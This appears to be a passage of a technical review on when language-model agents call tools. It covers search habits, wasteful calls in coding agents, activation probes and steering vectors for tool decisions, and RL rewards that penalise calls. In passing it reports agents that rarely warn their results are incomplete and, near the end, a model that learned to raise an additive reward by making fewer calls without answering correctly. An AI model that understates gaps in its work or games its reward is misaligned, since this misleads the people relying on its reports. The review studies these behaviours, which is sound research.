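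Current products differ widely in how often they search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee et al., 2026) tested several models on the same 1,000 real user requests. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Searching clearly improved GPT-5.3-chat's answers, while its effect on Sonnet's was mixed.

Newer agents also stop too early on large jobs. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested whether agents could find every relevant document in collections of thousands, such as all the papers that report a certain drug reaction. Agents built on GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra found 63% to 70% of the relevant documents. They rarely warned that their lists might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of the collection. Claude Opus 5.5 found 82%, but it processed 2.56 times as many tokens as the collections contained. GPT-6-Luna,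 a much weaker model, found 81% by reading every document, and used fewer tokens than Opus.

A model can also search without opening any of the pages it finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and several open models on facts that had recently changed. In 53.6% of the cases where Luna used its own web search, it opened no page and relied on the short extracts in the results list. In a controlled version with seven model set-ups, answers based only on extracts were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Differences between models and questions could explain part of this gap, but a direct test points the same way. Gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the page was already in its prompt.

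### Searching for the sake of a citation

A search that can't change the agent's answer has no value to the agent under the value-of-information rule. It may still have value to the reader, who also has a decision to make. Suppose a reader needs two minutes to check a date alone, but only 30 seconds with a link to the right page. If the reader's time is worth $30 an hour, the link saves 75 cents. A search that costs five cents is worth making if at least one reader in 15 would check the date. The search is worth more when the reader has to show a source to someone else, as in a legal brief or a medical summary.

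A citation can make a wrong answer look verified to readers who never open the link. In one run, Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. Luna searched once, opened none of the 18 results, and answered yes, citing PayPal's own site.

That page was itself out of date, but more often the cited page shows that the answer is wrong. When Walters and colleagues asked for sources, the models attached 33 citations to outdated answers, and in 27 cases the page contradicted the answer. A reader or the agent could have found the mistake by opening the page, so an agent that searches for a citation should normally read the page it cites.

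Guo and colleagues' training rule would discourage all such searches, because it favours the response without tools whenever the two answers match. To keep the useful ones, a developer would have to compare sources as well as answers, and prefer a sourced answer to the same answer without sources when the user has asked for evidence or is likely to check it.

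## Auditing long runs call by call

Paired runs work well for tasks that take one or two calls, but coding agents need far more. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied four set-ups, in which the average run took between 30 and 78 steps. Comparing such a run with one that had no tools would show what the calls achieved together, but not which of them mattered.

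To measure one call properly, researchers would have to stop the run just before it, then continue many times with the call and many times without it. With ten continuations each way, a run of 40 calls would need 800 continuations. In 2026, researchers introduced three methods that need less computation. They made the agent commit to an answer before and after each call, asked an LLM judge whether each call helped, or asked a judge which calls could be deleted from a finished run.

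### Forcing an answer before and after each call

*ToolGate*, published in June 2026, tests agents on multiple-choice questions about images. The main agent, Qwen3-VL-30B, had six tools, including ones for reading text, detecting objects and cropping. Just before and after each call, the experimenters made it pick an answer from what it had seen so far. Of 15,782 calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one, and 78.3% did neither.

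The net gain is 1.9 right answers per 100 calls. The agent averaged 2.73 calls per question, so its calls raised its accuracy by roughly five percentage points. Some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance, and a control in which the tools returned irrelevant text would have shown how many.

Some of the harm is real, though. When the experimenters falsely reported that a detector had not found an object that was in the picture, the model had a 14% probability of saying it could see the object, compared with 99% after a true report. Telling it to distrust tools that contradicted what it saw raised the 14% to only 46%.

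They placed a small classifier between the agent and its tools to cut the waste. The classifier reads the question, the run so far and the proposed call, then either lets the call through or skips it and notifies the agent.

| Agent | Classifier trained on | Calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | No classifier | 2.73 | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Runs from the same benchmarks | 1.02 | 72.5% |
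| Qwen3-VL-30B | Runs on other image questions | 1.00 | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | No classifier | 1.34 | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Runs on other image questions | 0.20 | 75.3% |

The rows with other image questions are the better guide to a new task, because the 1.7-point gain depended on training data from the same benchmarks. Those rows show that the agents could drop most of their calls without losing accuracy.

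A classifier that used only the agent's choice of tool did almost as well, with 72.1% accuracy and 1.34 calls per question. Much of the waste therefore came from particular tools, and a developer might eliminate it by removing them. When the decision was left to the agent, which had to report whether each call was worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls per question and its accuracy fell to 60%.

Forced answers miss delayed benefits, as *ToolGate* acknowledges. Suppose an agent crops a photograph to a street sign and then reads the text on it. Its answer may still be wrong after the crop, so the crop appears useless and the reading gets all the credit. The classifier learned from this same measure, since its training data marked a call as worth making only if the call immediately corrected the answer and the run ended correctly. Accuracy held up anyway, so such chains of calls probably mattered little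 on these benchmarks. They matter much more in software work, where an agent may read a dozen files before it can attempt a fix.

### Asking a judge whether each call helped

A judge model can recognise progress before the agent's answer changes. In July 2026, Iskandar and Gamez gave GPT-5.4 the record of a run up to each call and the record just after it, and asked it to judge whether the call had made success more likely. Their measure, tool efficiency, is the share of calls it judged to have done so. The 25 tasks required agents to diagnose and fix software faults, with access to the software's logs, the developers' chat and an issue tracker.

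The table shows the judge's verdicts on the calls that GPT-5.3-Codex made.

| Tool | Useful calls | Other calls | Useful minus other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 52 | 27 | +25 |
| Issue tracker | 23 | 53 | −30 |
| Chat | 7 | 42 | −35 |

Iskandar and Gamez treat a tool as useful if its value in the last column is positive and as removable otherwise. The signs were the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then checked these classifications by removing tools and counting how many of the 25 tasks each model solved.

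| Tools available | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, issue tracker and chat | 8 | 9 |
| Logs only | 9 | 9 |
| None of the three | 6 | 5 |

The pattern fits their conclusion, but the differences are too small to establish it. GPT-5.3-Codex solved three more tasks with the logs than without them. Even if those were the only tasks whose outcome changed, all three would change in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. For Gemini's four tasks, the probability is one in eight. Pooling the models gives seven out of seven, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But both models worked on the same 25 tasks, and if two outcomes had changed in the other direction while the net gain stayed at seven, the figure would rise to 6.5%. Iskandar and Gamez ran each set twice with consistent totals, so luck within a run is less of a concern, but the repeat runs don't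 add any tasks.

The evidence that the chat and issue tracker are useless is even weaker. If a tool were decisive in one task out of 20, a sample of 25 tasks would have a 28% chance of containing no such task.

Adding up the signs of the calls' utilities also ignores how much each call helped. Suppose one call raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.9 and the next four change nothing. The tool has added 0.6 to the chance of success, but its score is 1 − 4 = −3. Under this rule, any tool that helps on fewer than half of its calls counts as removable, however much the useful calls help. GPT-5.3-Codex made 23 useful and 53 unhelpful calls to the issue tracker, while Gemini made 26 useful and 21 unhelpful calls to the logs. The tracker counts as removable and the logs as useful mainly because of the difference in unhelpful calls.

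Removing the chat and tracker doubled GPT-5.3-Codex's average tool efficiency, from 36% to 72%, because those tools had the most unhelpful calls. Its use of the logs barely changed. Across all tasks, the judge rated 66% of its log calls useful before the removal and 67% after. The practical benefit was that calls to the three tools fell from 204 to 87 with no visible loss of success.

### Marking the calls a run could do without

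In November 2026, Ye and colleagues used a judge to find unnecessary calls while developing a method for training agents to make fewer of them. They collected 221 runs by Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters on GAIA, a test of long research tasks that call for web searches, page reading and code. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, marked each call that the agent could have dropped or merged with a neighbouring call without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. It marked 68% of all calls. The larger model was only slightly less wasteful, with at least one removable call in 80% of its runs, compared with 86% for the smaller one.

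The table sorts the waste into three forms. It covers the 183 runs with at least one removable call, and a run can appear in more than one row.

| Form of waste | Share of these runs | Wrong answers in runs with this form |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that return nothing new | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeated calls | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Unused clues | 41.5% | 73.7% |

Calls that return nothing new include those that stray off topic, those that confirm a fact the agent has already established, and extra calls where one would do. A repeated call closely matches an earlier one in its tool, inputs and result. Some agents got stuck repeating calls until they reached the limit of 20.

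An unused clue is a lead that appears in a result but that the agent doesn't follow. In one run, the smaller model needed figures by country for the years 2001 to 2010. A link to a World Bank table containing them appeared in the results of six searches, but the model never opened it. It used all 20 calls, five of which the judge considered useful, and gave no answer. This is both over-calling and under-calling, because the agent kept searching instead of making the one call that would have helped. A penalty on the number of calls would discourage the extra searches but wouldn't teach the agent to open the table.

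The error rates don't show how much damage each form does. Hard questions lead to both more failed searches and more wrong answers, so repetition may often be a symptom of difficulty.

Nobody reran these tasks without the marked calls, so the 68% depends on the judge. Ye and colleagues checked it on a second, larger set of runs, where a mechanical rule flagged 1,307 near-duplicate calls and the judge marked 99.8% of them as removable. But near-duplicates are the easiest cases, and it is much harder to judge whether a third source was excessive or whether a search that found nothing had been worth trying. For the second set, the judge also had the correct answer and the whole run, which the agent lacked when it chose its calls.

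The 9-billion-parameter model trained to make fewer tool calls provides some indirect support. On the 37 questions that it and the original model both answered correctly every time, it made 57.5% fewer calls. More than half of the original model's calls on those questions were evidently avoidable, though the questions were probably among the easier ones.

The methods can give different results for the same call. When an agent has to find a novelist's name before it can look up where the novelist studied, forced answers would probably show no change after the first search. Iskandar and Gamez's judge would probably rate that search as useful, and Ye and colleagues' judge should keep the search because the evidence depends on it. But if the agent had first looked up the wrong novelist, a judge could easily mark that lookup as removable, even if it was a sensible guess.

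### Repeated reading and testing in coding agents

In software work, a program can do part of the audit by checking whether an agent has already read the same lines or run the same test. Hu and colleagues automatically checked 1,200 runs on SWE-bench Verified for three kinds of repetition: reading code that an earlier read had fully covered, writing a script almost identical to an earlier one, and rerunning a test without changing the code in between. At least one of these appeared in 79% to 98% of tasks, depending on the set-up.

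The next table compares the average share of a task's cost that went to each habit in two harnesses that both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model.

| Habit | Claude Code | Mini-SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading code | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| Rewriting similar scripts | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| Rerunning tests on unchanged code | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Total | 6.9% | 21.2% |

The same main model wasted three times as large a share in Mini-SWE-Agent, the simpler harness, as in Claude Code. Mini-SWE-Agent edits files through shell commands, which can fail without any message, so the model often rereads the file to see whether an edit worked. Claude Code's editing tool shows the updated code. Its weakness is that the cheaper helper agents it sends to explore the code return only summaries. About half of Claude Code's repeated reads were the main agent opening code that a helper had already read. The main agent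 had never seen that code, so these reads result from dividing up the work and are little evidence of the model's judgement.

Some test reruns also had a purpose, such as recovering output that had been cut off, but others did not. In one Claude Code run, the agent ran the same test eight times without changing the code and got the same missing-module error each time.

Comparing only the text of calls will miss some repetition. *TraceLite* (2026) describes a run by GPT-5.6-Luna in which two different commands returned the same list of code changes. A necessary call can also return mostly redundant text. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) reports waste in almost all of 100 runs by an agent based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A common source was an editing tool that printed the new code again after each edit.

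Reducing wasteful calls doesn't always save money. Hu and colleagues gave the agents CodeGraph, a tool that looks up functions and the links between them. Claude Code's repeated reads fell by more than 75%, but its cost rose by 8% on one benchmark and 12% on another. Each CodeGraph query returned at least eight times as much text as an ordinary read, and the expensive main model now did the reading that the helpers had done.

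Seven general rules in the prompt worked much better. They told the agent, for example, to reuse what it had already read and to rerun a test only after a change or new evidence. Costs fell by 8% to 42% in six of eight comparisons, and success dropped measurably in only one, by 1.5 points. The rules may have succeeded because they named particular habits to avoid, whereas *ToolGate*'s prompts had asked for restraint in general terms.

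Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents need to run code at all. In *To Run or Not to Run*, they gave three agents 200 bugs from SWE-bench, once with unrestricted testing and once with the project's dependencies missing and an instruction not to run tests.

| Agent | Solved without testing | Solved with testing | Tokens saved without testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 63.5% | 65.5% | 56–62% |
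| Codex (GPT-5.2) | 73.5% | 74% | 1–13% |
| OpenCode (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) | 10% | 10% | 26–68% |

Of the 600 pairs of runs, 29 succeeded only with testing and 24 only without it. One reason for the small benefit is that the agents' own tests were a poor guide to whether a fix was right. Claude Code tested its work on 80 of the bugs it failed to fix under both conditions, and at least one of its tests passed in 65 of those cases.

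Developers may still have good reason to allow testing. With Claude Code, testing used about 75,000 more input tokens and 22,000 more output tokens per bug, which would cost about 74 cents at Opus 5.5 prices. If the two-point gain is real, each additional fix costs about $37, which is cheap compared with an engineer's time. But the gain may not be real, since the data are compatible with anything from a three-point loss to a seven-point gain. Lin and colleagues also note that testing may matter more for work such as improving performance or finding security flaws.

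OpenCode solved the most bugs when told that it had a budget of one test run, but it still attempted about 12 per bug, slightly more than with no limit. The paper's own logs therefore contradict its suggestion that a weak model does best with a single test run.

Comparisons between agents make testing look more valuable. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Agents that read more before editing and checked more afterwards succeeded more often. On one task, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 took almost the same number of steps, 37 and 36. Claude made one edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 made edits with 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests, and failed. But GPT-4 was the weaker programmer, so its failure can't be attributed to the missing tests alone. Lin and colleagues changed only the access to testing,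 so their experiment is better evidence of what testing itself contributes.

The number of steps is just as hard to interpret. Failed runs are usually longer, but Mehtiyev and Assunção found the reverse when they compared different agents on the same task, perhaps because better agents are more thorough. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* avoids that problem by running each of eight models four times on every task. Success rose a little from a model's cheapest run to its second cheapest and then levelled off, while repeated views and edits of the same files increased sharply in the expensive runs. For a given agent and task, spending beyond a modest level seems to have gone mostly to repeated work.

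### When more calls pay

An audit of the calls an agent made will miss most of the calls it should have made. Researchers can look for those by letting the agent make more calls and seeing whether it succeeds more often. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, using BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 6.3% right with no tools. The table shows its results under different limits, applied separately to searches and page visits.

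| Limit for each tool | Told how many calls remain | Searches made | Pages opened | Cost per question | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents | 10.3% |
| 30 | No | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents | 10.5% |
| 100 | No | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents | 12.6% |
| 10 | Yes | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents | 12.8% |

Raising the call limit from 30 to 100 barely changed how many calls the agent made, because it usually stopped long before reaching the limit. It stopped when it believed it had the answer or thought it was stuck, but it was wrong on seven questions out of eight. Telling it how many calls remained helped about as much as raising the limit tenfold, and with a limit of 10 it opened nearly twice as many pages.

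Liu and colleagues then built a system that plans its searches around the remaining budget, checks each proposed answer against the question, and starts again if the check fails. With a limit of 100, it answered 24.6% of the questions correctly, nearly twice the ordinary agent's score. It also beat a majority vote over repeated ordinary runs at every budget they tried, so the improvement came from using calls better as well as making more of them.

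Much of the gain came from work that an audit could easily have marked as waste. The system got 18.7% of questions right when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, and 24.6% when it kept making new attempts until the budget ran out and a judge chose among the answers. On questions this hard, answers that passed the check were still wrong often enough to justify further searching.

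## What models know internally, and why they over-call

When an agent searches for something it could have answered without searching, it may have misjudged its own ability. Or its activations may contain a good estimate of that ability that has little effect on whether it searches. The model has to learn to estimate its ability only in the first case. In the second, it just needs a way to use the estimate it already has.

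### Reading need before the model writes

Sun and colleagues looked for such an estimate in six models. They fitted a probe to each model's activations just before it began to respond, using 900 When2Tool tasks labelled by whether the model failed them without tools. They then tested the probe on 2,250 other tasks from When2Tool.

They evaluated each probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random task the model failed alone than to a random task the model solved. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The six probes ranged from 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B.

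The probes also scored between 0.86 and 0.96 on the easy tasks alone, so they did more than tell easy tasks from hard ones. But the easy tasks come from 15 environments, and a probe could score well just by detecting the kinds of task that a model tends to fail. Sun and colleagues tried to rule this out by training probes on only three of the five environments in each category. These probes worked about as well, but they were tested on all five environments, so three fifths of the test tasks came from environments used in training.

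### Using the probe to save calls

Probe&Prefill uses the probe's prediction to choose the first sentence of the model's response. If the predicted need for a tool is below a chosen threshold, the response begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then continues from that sentence, though it may still act against it.

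With the threshold at 0.5, the six models made 38% fewer calls on average and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. They lost about 0.036 correct answers per call saved, compared with 0.184 when Sun and colleagues told the models to use tools sparingly. The method was also more selective, removing 0.66 calls per easy task and 0.24 per hard task.

The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Calls before | Calls after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
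|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,709 | 2,128 | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,118 | 1,309 | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,708 | 2,381 | 79.5% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,377 | 2,871 | 83.1% | 88.3% |

Llama-3.3-70B's improvement probably has little to do with the probe. Moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 changed which sentence most responses began with, but the model made between 2,804 and 2,976 calls at every setting, and its accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 89.2%. Either sentence seems to have stopped it from repeating calls. When Sun and colleagues forced the model to follow the probe's prediction, by writing the start of the answer or tool call for it, its accuracy at the 0.5 threshold fell to 56%.

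The evidence for the probe is stronger on Qwen3-4B. Sun and colleagues compared it with a method that asked the model whether it could solve the task without tools and used the reply to choose the opening sentence. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% with the model's own reply, so the activations contained information about whether a tool was needed that the reply did not convey. Training Qwen3-4B on examples built from the same kind of labels raised its accuracy by two points but did not reduce the number of calls.

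Results on ordinary search questions were weaker. Sun and colleagues trained new probes for Qwen3-4B on six sets of factual questions, and AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.84. On 250 questions from HotpotQA, which require two linked facts, the method cut searches from 802 to 404 and raised accuracy from 26% to 28.8%. But telling the model that tool use was *mandatory* cut searches even further, to 367, with accuracy still at 26%, or seven fewer correct answers than with the method. Many of the 802 searches were evidently repeats, which a developer can remove without estimating whether a search is needed.

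### The gap between need and action

Cheng and colleagues also trained one set of probes to predict whether the model needed the tool, using their stricter label from ten attempts per question, and a second set to predict whether the model would call it. The probes could often predict both. In most cases where the model's decision conflicted with its need, the need probe was correct. They call this a "knowing-doing gap".

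They then used the need probe to control calls, forcing one when it predicted need and blocking calls when it didn't. On held-out arithmetic problems, wrong decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen needed the calculator on only about 14.5% of the problems, so never calling would have achieved most of its improvement without a probe. Llama needed it on about 41%, so always calling or never calling would have been wrong far more often than the probe.

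The comparison favours the probe, because Cheng and colleagues trained it on the need labels and the models had no such training. A classifier that only counted the digits in each problem might also beat the models' decisions, which would look like the same gap. Cheng and colleagues also found that the activation directions for need and action were nearly at right angles in the last layers, just before the model writes its first token. This suggests that the decision makes little use of the need signal but doesn't prove it, because activations along two different directions can still rise and fall together.

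### Need is easier to predict than utility

An agent has to predict more than need, because a model can need help that the tool can't give. Wu and colleagues trained small neural networks on the activations of their six open models, one to predict need and others to predict whether a call would improve the score. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models, calculated from the paper's results.

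| Search task | Need | Utility | Utility, with the tool's description added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing entities | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Real users' questions | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Short factual questions | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Need was easier to predict than utility on all three tasks, though only slightly on two of them. Wu and colleagues say this is because utility depends on what the tool returns, which a model's activations can't contain before the call. A description of the search engine doesn't reveal what it will return either, which fits the last column. The utility labels may also be noisier, because each one compares two answers instead of judging one.

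Results varied widely around these averages. On the entity task, AUROC for need ranged from 0.55 for Mistral, hardly better than guessing, to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most of these figures are well below those on When2Tool, where a task's difficulty is often visible in surface features such as the size of the numbers.

Ranking requests by predicted need still helped some models when searches were limited. With searches allowed on 40% of the entity requests, Qwen3-30B-IT's score rose from 0.74 to 0.78 and Mistral's from 0.70 to 0.75, while GPT-OSS-120B's stayed at 0.72.

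The need estimator hurt performance where search itself was harmful. On the real users' questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.57 when it decided for itself whether to search, which it did 38% of the time. With the estimator, it searched 68% of the time and its score fell to 0.50. The estimator may well have correctly predicted that the model's unaided answers would be poor, but the search results often made them worse.

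Asking a model whether it needs help is less dependable than using the need estimator. For most models, the estimator was more accurate than the model's reply, which also changed with the wording of the question. GPT-5.5 sometimes called a tool after replying that it didn't need help.

### A direction that controls the call

If calls don't follow need closely, something else must be driving them. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for that cause using pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb. Qwen3-8B began its response with a tool call when asked to "write" a function, and with ordinary text when asked to "discuss" the same function. They kept 500 pairs with this contrast and used 300 of them to find how the model's activations differed between the two cases.

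They subtracted the model's layer 24 activations for each "discuss" request from those for its partner, and averaged the differences to get what they call the tool-call vector. On the 200 remaining pairs, adding this vector to the activations turned every text response into a tool call, and subtracting it turned every tool call into text. Unlike a probe's accuracy, this result shows that the vector affects the model's decision.

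The vector also worked on web search, database queries and email after its size was adjusted. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it produced calls on 70% of turns that would otherwise have been text. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5%. Gong and colleagues found similar vectors in six other models, though the one in Granite-3.3-8B transferred poorly to new tools.

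They then removed parts of the set-up prompt, which sets out the agent's role, its tools and the format for a call. The table gives the average probability that Qwen3-8B's response began with a tool call. Analysis requests used verbs such as "discuss", and neutral requests used neither kind of verb.

| Parts of the set-up prompt | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tools and call format | 0.85 | 0.004 |
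| Role and tools | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |
| Role and call format | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Call format only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

Unsurprisingly, the model stopped writing calls when the prompt no longer showed how to write them. The last row is much stranger, because the model almost always began a tool call even though the prompt described no tools. The call format evidently makes the model call tools by default, at least when the user presents a task. Empty messages and unrelated questions didn't trigger calls.

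Analysis verbs suppress this default of calling a tool, while requests to write or build something mostly leave it in place. Gong and colleagues traced part of the suppression to particular components of the network. When they switched off five of about 655,000 components, the call rate on analysis requests rose from zero to 25.5%.

This could explain why Mistral never searched when Wu and colleagues asked what it *knew* about an entity, although it often searched on other tasks. But Gong and colleagues held the task fixed and varied the verb, so their experiment doesn't show how the vector responds when the same request becomes harder. They also ran Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode, and a model that reasons first may reach the decision differently.

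### Calls that don't track ability

Zeng and colleagues propose that models misjudge what they know. To measure a model's ability, they had it answer each math problem 1,024 times without tools. They then gave it Python, ran it eight more times on each problem, and compared its Python calls with its success rate without tools.

The number of calls hardly depended on the model's unaided success rate, although more able models should call less. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls even on problems it solved alone more than 90% of the time, yet Python stopped improving its accuracy once its unaided success rate reached about 80%. On problems it almost never solved alone, it often made no call. In a cruder comparison on GSM8K that included newer models, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.86 calls on problems it could usually solve alone and 0.88 on the others, while GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 and 0.20.

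As a remedy, Zeng and colleagues collected pairs of solutions to the same problem, one with at most one or two tool calls and one with many, and trained the models to prefer the one with fewer calls. Calls fell by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, a model that had learned to use Python through RL. Accuracy rose on average by about one and three points, respectively. But on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.3%.

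These results establish that calls don't track ability. Zeng and colleagues interpret them as showing that the models underestimate themselves, but a fixed habit of calling would give the same pattern. The remedy's success is consistent with both explanations, because a model can learn to prefer solutions with fewer calls without changing its estimate of what it knows. Training on pairs from problems that the model usually fails would be a useful control. If calls on easy problems fell just as much, the training would be weakening a general habit.

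### When only right answers count

Their other explanation is the reward used in RL. Training that rewards only right answers doesn't penalize tool calls, so under that reward a call is worth making even if it raises the chance of a right answer by only one in ten thousand.

During this kind of reinforcement learning, the average number of calls a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model made on AIME problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8. The trained Qwen2.5 models exceeded even the largest number of calls in any correct solution among 1,024 sampled per problem from each model before training.

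Some of the extra calls may still have been useful, because accuracy rose sharply during training. To find out how many were avoidable, Zeng and colleagues trained the models further with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers.

| Model and test | Calls, right answers only | Accuracy | Calls, with penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 2.2 | 92.3% | 0.3 | 92.4% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 4.5 | 40.0% | 2.3 | 35.8% |
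| 7B, AIME 2025 | 8.6 | 23.3% | 2.5 | 24.2% |
| 32B, GSM8K | 0.5 | 94.1% | 0.1 | 94.9% |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 3.2 | 56.9% | 1.5 | 59.2% |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 4.1 | 54.7% | 1.7 | 53.3% |

The smaller model made two thirds fewer calls, and its average accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The larger model made about 60% fewer calls, and its average accuracy rose by about half a point. Most of the calls were therefore avoidable, at least with Python on mathematics problems, the only setting tested.

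The lack of a penalty for tool calls can't fully explain over-calling. A reward for right answers doesn't encourage calls that change nothing, and it discourages calls that lower accuracy. Yet on problems the models could usually solve alone, most models did worse with Python. Ordinary open models averaged 0.86 calls on those problems, compared with 1.42 for four models trained with RL for tool use. RL seems to have strengthened an existing tendency to over-call.

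### Knowledge of need, or difficulty?

Sun and colleagues conclude that models already know when they need a tool, while Zeng and colleagues conclude that models misperceive their limits. Their data don't conflict, because Sun and colleagues predicted failure from activations and Zeng and colleagues counted calls. A model could produce both results if its activations contained information about whether it needed a tool, but its calls depended mostly on the set-up prompt and the wording of the request.

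The claim that models *know* when they need a tool is harder to defend, because a probe may be detecting how difficult a task looks to anyone. Multiplying twelve-digit numbers, for example, looks hard to any model. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) tested probes on 60 models and found that they detected human-labelled difficulty much more easily than difficulty derived from the models' own performance. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports the same contrast for probes applied before the model starts its answer. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate.

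Simple features of the text can sometimes replace the probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a baseline that used only features such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt predicted correctness better than every probe of the model's pre-answer activations, when applied outside the data it was fitted to. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a separate program given only the text of the request could identify the model's choice of tool about as well as the model's activations could.

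Sun and colleagues compared their need probe with one trained only to separate easy tasks from hard ones. At about 0.46 calls per task, the need probe gave 84.8% accuracy and the difficulty probe 82.2%. The need labels therefore added some information, but it could have been a finer measure of difficulty, and the difficulty probe also had fewer training examples. They acknowledge that the comparison doesn't rule out surface cues.

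*Masked by Consensus* (2026) offers a better test by trying to predict one model's correctness from another model's activations on the same question. If both models' activations predict it equally well, the probe is probably detecting a property of the question that both models represent. If the model's own activations predict it better, they contain information about that model in particular.

The test should concentrate on tasks where the two models differ. Suppose both solve 60 of 100 tasks, both fail 30, and each solves the five of the remaining ten that the other fails. A score that ranks the 30 shared failures highest, the ten tasks where they differ in the middle and the 60 shared successes lowest has an AUROC of 0.99 for either model, even though it uses no information specific to either. On the ten tasks where they differ, its AUROC is 0.5. An AUROC of 0.96 over all of When2Tool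 therefore doesn't show that a model has any self-knowledge. Sun and colleagues ran six models on the same tasks, so their data would allow this comparison.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares two answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant, and finds that activations still help to tell the right answer from the wrong one. But this method can't show what a model's activations contain, before it starts to write, about whether it needs a tool, because two attempts at the same prompt have the same activations until the first word.

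A developer who only wants fewer calls may not care which explanation is right, as long as difficulty predicts the model's failures. The difference matters more when the model improves, because a probe that measures difficulty will keep recommending calls for tasks that look hard but the model can now do alone.

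## Training agents with rewards that charge for calls

A probe can steer a model's tool calls from outside, but training can change the model's own tendency to make them. Zeng and colleagues eliminated most of two models' Python calls by subtracting 0.05 per call from the reward for correct answers. Since 2025, several groups have worked on how to include such a penalty in the reward, because a badly designed one trains a model to skip calls it needs.

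### How a group of attempts trains a model

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, often 16, and training compares each attempt's reward with those of the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

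Suppose a model attempts a question four times. The first three attempts are right and use zero, one and three calls. The fourth is wrong and uses none. If the reward depends only on correctness, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so training encourages the attempt with three calls as much as the right attempt with none.

### OTC-PO

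Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, the preprint of the paper that defined tool productivity, multiply the reward for a right answer by a factor that shrinks as calls increase. They call the method Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC-PO). In the GRPO version, *m* is the number of calls in the attempt, *n* is the fewest calls with which the model has answered the question correctly during training, and *c* is the call limit. The factor is

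- 1 if *m* = *n*
- cos(π*m* / (2*m* + *c*)) if *n* = 0 and *m* > 0
- sin(π*m* / (*m* + *n*)) if *n* > 0.

Suppose the limit is four calls and the model has once answered the question without any. A right answer then earns 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two, 0.59 with three and 0.5 with four. If the fewest calls the model has used in a right answer is one, then one call earns the full reward and two earn 0.87. A wrong answer earns nothing regardless of the number of calls, so a right answer always earns more than a wrong one. When Wang and colleagues added the two rewards instead of multiplying them, the model learned to increase its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

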